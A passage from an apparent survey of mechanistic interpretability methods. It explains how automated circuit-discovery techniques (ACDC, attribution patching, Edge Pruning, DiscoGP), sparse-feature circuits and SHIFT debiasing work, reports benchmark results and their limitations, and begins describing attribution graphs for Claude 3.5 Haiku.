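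The choice of threshold matters just as much on the name-completion task. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, which the higher threshold had missed, but it also included several heads outside the hand-made circuit. A researcher without a reference circuit would have little basis for choosing between the two results.

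The order of the tests can also affect which circuit ACDC finds. In the earlier redundancy example, where either a or b is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated runs on larger models can return different circuits for the same task.

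Each test takes a forward pass over the whole dataset, so the running time grows with the number of edges. A name-completion run with whole heads as nodes took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. When the researchers split each head into its query, key and value, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate from gradients. Let e be the activation an edge carries and L the measure of performance. For a small change in e,

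L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken at the clean activation. The last term is the estimated effect of patching the edge, and serves as its attribution score:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Le Cun and colleagues could ignore this first-order term because training had already brought it to zero. The gradient of a task measure with respect to an activation is generally not zero, so here the first-order term alone can serve as the estimate.

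For each pair of prompts, the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every e_corrupted.
2. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every e_clean.
3. A backward pass from L gives the gradient at the input of every node.

This is enough to score every edge because a node's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry. A small change in what one edge carries changes the sum by the same amount, so all the edges into a node share one gradient, and each score is a single dot product. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

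EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the kind of patching that ACDC carries out exactly, and does so poorly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Syed and colleagues therefore suggest running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then ACDC on the rest.

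A gradient can also be zero where the true effect is large. Take

f(x) = min(1, x), with clean x = 2 and corrupted x = 0

At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and the estimated change is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The true change is f(0) − f(2) = 0 − 1 = −1. KL divergence has this problem on every edge, so EAP can't use it. The divergence measures the distance from the clean output, so on the clean run it is at its minimum of 0 and all its gradients are zero.

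### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve this with integrated gradients, an older technique for estimating how much each input token matters. They average the gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, instead of using only the gradient at the clean prompt. In the example, the gradient is 1 for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x between 1 and 2, so its average over the path is ½. The estimate becomes (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is exactly right.

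The full method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. Write z for the clean embeddings and z′ for the corrupted ones. For an edge from node u to node v,

score(u, v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂v at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m

where ∂L/∂v is the gradient at v's input. The researchers use m = 5, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Five points give a coarse average. In the example they fall at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8.

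Blending the whole prompt changes every activation at once, so averaging the gradient over many steps still does not give the exact effect of patching one edge. But blending helps detect redundant parts. Suppose x is the sum a + b from the redundancy example, with each part falling from 1 to 0. Patching either part alone changes nothing, and the gradient at the clean input is zero. Along the blended path, however, the average gradient is ½, so each part scores (0 − 1) × ½ = −½. The two scores add up to the true joint effect of −1.

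Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On greater-than, EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP circuits at small sizes. The difference was much larger for subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges had no faithfulness on that task, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, many of the heads EAP selected received no information about the prompt.

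Neither EAP nor EAP-IG did well on name completion. When measured by logit difference, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they agreed better with them on the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most in a small circuit. RelP, another remedy for misleading gradients, changes the rules of the backward pass instead of averaging over several inputs.

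The same experiments cast doubt on judging a method by how much its circuits overlap with known ones, which is how ACDC and EAP had earned their reputations. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other", with the answer "gems") and the circuit for naming a country from its capital had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Moderate overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task.

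### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

ACDC considers edges in sequence, and EAP scores each one without regard to which others will remain. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead optimise all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from component j to component i a mask value z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

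input(i) = Σ [ z(j,i) · y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) · ỹ(j) ]

where y(j) is component j's output in the current run and ỹ(j) its output on the counterfactual prompt. At z = 1 the edge is intact, and at z = 0 it carries only the counterfactual activation. At 0.3 it carries a mixture, which lets gradient descent adjust the value gradually. The training objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target size. At the end, a cut-off turns each mask value into 0 or 1.

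Giving every component its own mixture of earlier outputs takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store all of those outputs separately. An ordinary transformer stores only one running sum at each position.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on a name-completion task with 30 templates. Every circuit in the table leaves out about 96.6% of the edges, and a lower divergence is better.

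| Method | 200 prompts: KL, time | 400 prompts: KL, time | 100,000 prompts: KL, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 0.88, 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.66, 43 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.22, 49 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

A random choice between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing. Edge Pruning's time barely changes because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. Edge Pruning also has an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on the divergence, which EAP cannot use. The researchers measured the divergence on separate test prompts, so the gap doesn't come from memorised examples. The comparison did not include EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time.

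On the greater-than task, Edge Pruning was again considerably more faithful than both alternatives, especially for very small circuits. The three methods were much closer on a simpler name-completion task with only one template. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs.

The researchers then moved to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that contained an instruction and another using prompts that contained three solved examples.

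| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared by both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit and perform well above chance in both settings, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy slightly overstates how closely the circuits match the full model. The instruction circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate than the model, but it gives a different answer on 10% of prompts.

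The search used 32 H100 graphics processors. Most of the circuit remained unexplained, because a list of a thousand edges does not show what information each one carries. Bhaskar and colleagues examined a small region by hand and formed a conjecture about it. They warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### DiscoGP: a circuit that has to work alone

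Most of these methods fill the gaps in a circuit with activations from another prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, consider this too lenient, since those activations still contain most of the original sentence. On name completion, the activations an edge carried on the clean and altered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Their method, DiscoGP, sets removed parts to zero, so the circuit has to work alone. It learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, and minimises

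loss = L_faith + λ₁ L_complete + λ₂ L_sparse

The first term is low when the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The second is low when the rest of the model does no better than chance at picking among the possible answers. The third is low when few weights and edges remain.

On name completion, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges and chose the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. On a set of factual questions, DiscoGP scored 98.5% and ACDC scored 0.1%.

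These results do not show that ACDC picked the wrong edges. ACDC replaced the removed edges' activations with counterfactual ones during its search, but Yu and colleagues tested its circuit with zeros there. Miller and colleagues had found that this kind of mismatch can make a correct method appear to fail. The similarity of 0.996 is also weak evidence of a leak, because the two prompts differ very little and the task depends on that small difference. A circuit that works with zeros everywhere else is useful as a small stand-alone network, but it may need parts that only replace the constants zero ablation removes.

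Another concern with learned masks is that training, with millions of switches to adjust, may assemble a network that solves the task instead of finding the one the model uses. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tested this in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* by applying DiscoGP to speech models, including one with random weights. In distinguishing 15 vowels, circuits from the trained model HuBERT reached 89.2% accuracy, while circuits from an untrained HuBERT with an untrained classifier reached 77.3%.

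Wei and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that the circuits reflect what the model learned in training, and some of each circuit surely does. But the untrained network had no vowel-recognition mechanism to find, so choosing the masks was enough to create one. The trained model's circuit also beat the full model with a trained classifier, which scored 79.8%, whereas an accurate account of the full model should reproduce its mistakes. The researchers compare the effect of the masks to fine-tuning. A learned circuit's high accuracy therefore needs a control such as the untrained network before it counts as evidence about the original model.

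DiscoGP also needs a lot of memory. The memory for its edge masks grows with roughly the fourth power of model size when the numbers of layers and heads grow together. Wei and colleagues reduced the growth to the third power by cutting some connections between layers, but accuracy on the vowel task fell to 84.5%.

### A common benchmark

Each of these groups chose its own tasks, ablations and scores. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardised all three. Its circuit part has four tasks: name completion, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals, and a private test set includes names and objects absent from the public data. GPT-2 small can reliably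 do only name completion, with 92% accuracy compared with 6% on the colour questions, so the other tasks need larger models.

Instead of scoring one circuit, the benchmark scores a method over many circuit sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it may keep a proportion k of the edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method's circuits perform the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If the circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at half of the sizes and 0.8 at the other half, the CPR is 1.0, the same as if they matched the model at every size. The CMD is 0.2, because the excess and the shortfall both count as errors. A method that leaves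 out components that harm performance, such as the negative name movers, can raise its CPR while worsening its CMD.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. Both scores weight k evenly from 0 to 1, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges get only 1% of the weight. The 68-edge circuit for greater-than, with 0.2% of the edges, is in that range. A good rank therefore shows that a method orders edges well overall, but it is much weaker evidence about circuits small enough for a person to hope to read.

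Attribution and mask-learning methods performed best. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the version of EAP-IG that blends the input embeddings has the best average. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for name completion, which let the researchers check the selected edges directly.

A competition on the benchmark followed later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches worked particularly well. One combined several methods into an ensemble, as in the entry *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), and the other filtered out components whose measured contribution was unstable. Both reduce the influence of noise in any single set of scores, which suggests that such noise accounts for a good part of the remaining error. *CircuitKIT* (2026) has since made such comparisons easier to run by putting thirteen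 discovery algorithms into one library, with six diagnostics and matched baselines for the circuits they return.

### Token positions and observational data

Most of these searches treat a component as the same node at every token. In the greater-than circuit, though, the heads read the year at one position and the MLPs make the comparison at another, which a graph without positions can't show. ACDC had the same problem on the Python documentation task. Researchers working by hand had found that one head does different jobs at two positions, but ACDC's output showed it as a single node.

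Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended EAP to score edges separately at each position. Prompts vary in length, so the fifth token of one may correspond to the seventh of another. The researchers therefore used a schema to divide each prompt into spans that play the same roles across prompts. For greater-than, the spans might be the event, the start year and the words before the answer. The resulting circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. However, the graph has many more edges, and the prompts must share a structure that a schema can describe, which free-form text often lacks.

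*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that does without interventions altogether. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) calls it CircuitLasso, after the Lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps few predictors. In general, the Lasso predicts a value y from candidates x₁, x₂, … by choosing weights β that minimise

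Σ (y − Σ βⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

with the outer sum of squares taken over examples. The second term sets most of the weights to exactly zero. If y is the activation of a later component and the x's are activations of earlier ones, the weights that survive can serve as edges. The data come from ordinary runs of the model, with nothing patched. In its experiments CircuitLasso was about as accurate as methods based on interventions and took less computation, which made it practical for graphs with very large numbers of sparse-autoencoder features.

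This method supports weaker causal claims than patching does. If two features are always active together, ordinary runs can't show which of them a later component depends on, but patching them one at a time could. The model's computation is also nonlinear, and the paper cautions against reading the weights as exact causal effects. The method's edges are best treated as candidates to test by patching.

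## A profession classifier that used gender: finding and removing features

The searches described so far return heads, MLPs and edges, and someone still has to work out what information each one carries. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features, most of which people can interpret directly. They used one such circuit to repair a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned to recognise gender.

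### Features and errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion. In every layer they placed sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each one rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) its activation, b a constant vector and ε(x) the error term. With the error included, the right-hand side equals x exactly, so the rewriting does not change the model's output. Every feature activation and every error term becomes a node.

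The researchers estimated each node's effect from gradients, as EAP does for edges. For a measure m and a node with activation a,

effect ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · (average of ∂m/∂a at ten points between the two values)

This method changes only the node's own activation, so it is closer to a real ablation of one node than EAP-IG, which blends the whole prompt. However, nodes that feed into one another need separate runs. The estimate from a single gradient, which takes less compute, was accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream.

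When there is no counterfactual prompt, a_patch is zero. For a classifier, m can be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a feature has an activation of 4 and an average gradient of −0.05, setting it to zero changes m by about (0 − 4) × (−0.05) = 0.2, which multiplies the probability of the correct label by e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82. The researchers sum these effects over the tokens of each text, average over texts, and keep every node whose effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They select edges using a similar estimate and a second threshold. For the Pythia classifier, the thresholds were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges, so they would keep a feature with an average effect of 0.2.

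On subject-verb agreement, circuits of features needed about 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. The comparison favors features, because an error node counts as one node but has as many dimensions as the whole vector. The "neurons" here also include single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention output. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of features.

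### The biographies

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so either profession or gender was enough to classify every training example correctly. The classifier was a single linear layer that took as input the model's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

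Their editing method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Read each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same training data with those features still off.

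The Pythia circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers removed 55. One removed feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that was active on "RN" and "nurse". In Gemma, they removed 43 of 46 features.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

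| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
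| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

For male nurses and female professors, an answer matches either the profession or the gender, but never both. Accuracy on these two groups is therefore the profession score minus the gender score plus 50. For Pythia, it was 24.5% originally, 84.5% after SHIFT and 91.1% after retraining. The retraining used the same data that had caused the bias, but the bias did not return because the features that carried gender were off. In Gemma, removing the features also made the classifier worse at identifying professions, and retraining repaired this.

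Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers could not interpret the neurons, so for the neuron control they used the balanced set's gender labels to pick those with the most influence on gender, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. Removing neurons still worked less well, because those that mattered for gender also mattered for profession. However, the control removed only as many neurons as SHIFT removed features, and the agreement circuits suggest that a neuron usually accounts for less of a model's behaviour than a feature does. Human judgement chose features at least as well as the labels did. When the researchers used the same labels to pick Pythia features, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.9%.

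### Deleting the words instead

A simpler remedy works just as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports the results of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a classifier on the same biased set. The classifier reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group when it read from an early layer of Pythia. It reached 86.5% with the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

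The same post shows how much of SHIFT's effect came from single words. Removing only the 10 features found directly after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, gave 85.6%. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but just 58.5% for the worst group. SHIFT may therefore have worked here largely by, in effect, deleting gendered words. It still has the advantage that someone reading the circuit could discover the problem, whereas deleting words requires knowing about it beforehand.

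Harder tests exist. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT and added Amazon reviews, which have both a product category and a rating. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into a standard benchmark with the score

(A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data and A_balanced belongs to a classifier trained for the intended concept alone. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 in Pythia, and the neuron control scores 0.44. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses the benchmark to compare autoencoders. But the benchmark picks features with a classifier trained on the unwanted signal, so it measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates two known concepts. It can't show whether a person would notice an unknown one.

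In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tried to make Gemma-2-9B rely less on stereotypes about race, gender and profession while still recognising which group a name suggests. Word deletion could not achieve this, but removing features with high attribution scores reduced stereotyping and preserved name recognition. This suggests that the model uses at least partly different features for the two.

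### Pruning neurons without reading them

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, also set out to remove shortcuts, but nobody inspects the parts. Let M(q) be the highest logit the model gives after question q, whether or not that answer is right. For a neuron with weight w, they compute

score = average over q of w · ∫₀¹ ∂M(q; αw)/∂w dα

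where M(q; αw) is the highest logit when the neuron's weight has shrunk to a fraction α of its value. This applies integrated gradients to a weight instead of an activation, so the score estimates how much the model's favourite answer depends on the neuron.

They then set the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero. They choose the layer and the share of neurons, from 5% to 40%, by trying every combination and keeping the one with the best accuracy on about ten sample questions. This step requires the correct answers to those questions, although computing the scores does not. A model with 32 layers has 256 combinations, and accuracy on ten questions can take only 11 values, so many combinations must tie.

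The gains were nonetheless consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rose from 75.2% to 82.4%. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, it rose from 63.5% to 66.8%. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 42.5% to 52.9% at rating sentiment on a five-point scale. Results from five random draws of ten BoolQ questions had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points.

All of these gains are on new questions from the same benchmark that supplied the ten samples. They show that the method adapts a model to a benchmark from very few examples, but not that it improves generalisation to new tasks, which was the motivation for the work. The paper also does not identify any shortcut. Pruning 35% of the neurons in one layer, about 5,000, gave the best BoolQ accuracy in Llama 3.1. The only evidence that these neurons carried shortcuts is the higher accuracy, which could also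 come from removing a general leaning towards "yes". Random pruning changed most scores by no more than a few hundredths of a point, so the choice of neurons matters, but the comparison is little evidence of what the chosen neurons do.

### What the error terms hide

SHIFT lets people inspect what they remove, but only the part of the model's activations that the features capture. The autoencoders for Pythia captured between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the residual stream after a single layer with its reconstruction still raised the model's average loss by 0.24 to 0.58. With an increase of 0.58, the probability of the correct next token typically falls to about 56% of its former value (e^−0.58 ≈ 0.56). Performance also dropped severely when Marks and colleagues left the residual stream's error nodes out of their agreement circuits.

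The errors are also partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts a large part of the error vector. What the autoencoder misses could therefore include a concept that someone wants to remove. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised autoencoders to find rarer features, which explained some of what had been in the error nodes. With these autoencoders, SHIFT's score on the biographies rose from 88.5% to 90.2% before retraining, and from 93.1% to 93.4% after it.

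In the biographies experiment, the error terms probably contained little information about gender. SHIFT leaves these terms in place, and retraining on the biased set rewards the classifier for using any gender signal that remains, yet its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time on the balanced test set. The circuit alone could not have provided this evidence.

### One concept, many features

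Judging a feature by its most active examples can also mislead, because they do not show where it fails to respond. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the training objective encourages such gaps. Suppose an autoencoder has a general feature for "female" and a narrower one for the word "she", with perpendicular directions of length 1. If both have an activation of 1 on "she", a sparsity penalty that sums activations is 2. The autoencoder can instead turn the general feature off on "she" and point the narrow one along the sum of the two directions. The narrow feature then rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, which lowers the penalty. As a result, ablating the "female" feature removes nothing from "she".

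Splitting can also cause the threshold to exclude features that matter together. If a concept is split evenly across 20 features, each with an effect of 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 excludes them all, although together they might change the measure by 1.

Removing a single feature seldom changes a classifier's decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features of an image classifier one at a time. For each feature, the predicted class stayed the same on all 50 images where that feature was most active. SHIFT avoided this problem by removing dozens of features together, but it could still miss gender-related features that fell below the threshold or that a reader judged harmless.

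### Google DeepMind's negative results

Both weaknesses appeared in a practical test at Google DeepMind in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They compared a linear probe (a linear classifier, like the one for professions) on the full residual stream with probes that could use only a few features. They expected the feature probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

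The ordinary probe generalized better instead. On new datasets and new jailbreaks, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Probes with a single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, they fitted it and did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

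Part of the cause was that the autoencoder lost information. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking, a probe that read the autoencoder's whole reconstruction scored at most 0.002 worse on familiar test data, but 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the new data. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the rest came from badly learned features and how much came from "harmful intent" not being a simple combination of a few concepts.

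Features did help them find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training, so the correction also helped the ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods that use no autoencoder, both for probing and for spotting accidental correlations.

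After these and other disappointing comparisons, the DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool. Its results are strong evidence against using features to detect a concept when labelled examples exist. They are less relevant to SHIFT, which is meant for cases where no labels separate the wanted signal from the unwanted one, since a linear probe trained on the biased biographies would learn gender again.

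### Four autoencoders in Gemma 9B

Using three autoencoders per layer takes a lot of compute in a large model, and their errors add up. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from early 2025, uses only four autoencoders, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their input through the residual stream, so these four are enough to show which information the model needs.

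The design leaves out error nodes, partly because they can make a bad autoencoder score well. If an autoencoder reconstructed nothing, its error term would contain the whole activation, and a circuit made only of error nodes would be tiny and perfectly faithful but unreadable. The search also replaces the threshold with a learned mask over features, similar to the mask Edge Pruning learns over edges.

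One resulting circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. On all the tasks in the report, masks gave more faithful circuits than gradient scores for the same number of features. To check that the mask had not created a new mechanism, the researchers also ablated the agreement circuit in the full model, and the model lost its preference for the correct verb.

The most convincing evidence concerns Python dictionaries, which store values under keys. When code looks up a key that doesn't exist, Gemma should predict an error message. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated words, which suggested that Gemma would fail to predict the error if the requested name appeared in the dictionary as a value. On such a prompt, Gemma gave 66% probability to the first digit of an age and 8% to the start of the error message.

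The sparse placement doesn't show where or how the model computes anything. It also works poorly for some tasks. In the name-completion task, each possible name needs its own feature in all four autoencoders to pass through, so the circuits become large and hard to read.

### When to remove a feature instead of retraining

With enough balanced data, retraining is the better choice. For Pythia, training on balanced biographies matched SHIFT's overall accuracy, had higher accuracy on the worst group (91.9% against 89.0%) and needed no autoencoders. Ordinary fine-tuning also outperformed neuron pruning in Llama 2 7B. Pruning raised BoolQ accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, while fine-tuning on the full training set reached 88.8%.

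Removing features makes sense when the data cannot separate the two signals, for instance because every example of one class comes from a single source, or when nobody yet knows which signal to balance. In the second case, reading the circuit may be enough, because once people know that a classifier uses gender or question marks, they can often correct the data and retrain, as the DeepMind team did. Removing features leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only while the ablation is running. Pruning weights, which researchers have tried against harmful answers, changes the model itself.

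Even then, someone has to check that the removal worked. Marks and colleagues could check because they had set aside data with balanced labels. A user without such data would need to collect at least some examples of male nurses and female professors. A few dozen might be too few to train on, but would be enough to detect a classifier that gets three quarters of them wrong.

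## A two-step question in Claude 3.5 Haiku: graphs of learned features

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas and then of Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, also answers "Austin". It might go through Texas as well, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which. It used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), that draws a graph of features for one prompt at a time and needs no counterfactual prompt.

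### Replacing the MLPs

Marks and colleagues could only estimate how strongly one sparse-autoencoder feature affects another, because the signal passes through MLPs, and an MLP's response to one input depends on all its other inputs. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream x(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and their activations are

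a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature helps to imitate the MLP of its own layer only. Here it also contributes to the MLP outputs of all later layers, with a separate output direction for each. The imitation of the MLP output in layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

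Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The Haiku version has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. The team also trained a version with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model.

Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced it to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn in the ordinary transcoders. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

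### Making one prompt linear

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the next layer's input.

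A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it to each prompt. They add the exact error that the transcoder made at each layer and token, so that every logit matches the original. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. A transformer divides the residual stream by these denominators before each attention or MLP stage to keep its size stable.

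Without freezing, a stronger feature could change where a head attends, or increase the denominator and so shrink every other signal. With both fixed, a head only copies set proportions of earlier positions through a linear map, and normalisation is division by a constant. Between one feature and the next, everything is then linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

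where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the output directions of s to the input direction of t. These routes run through the residual stream and the frozen heads, but not through other features.

The total input to t, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 3 and weight 2, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5, and an error term that contributes −0.5. Its input is 6 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5, nearly all of it from "Dallas". This sum is exact, but only for the adjusted replacement model, whereas attribution patching would estimate such effects from the slope of a nonlinear function. Two models can produce the same outputs for a prompt and still react differently when someone changes a feature, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test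 it in the original model.

### Pruning the graph

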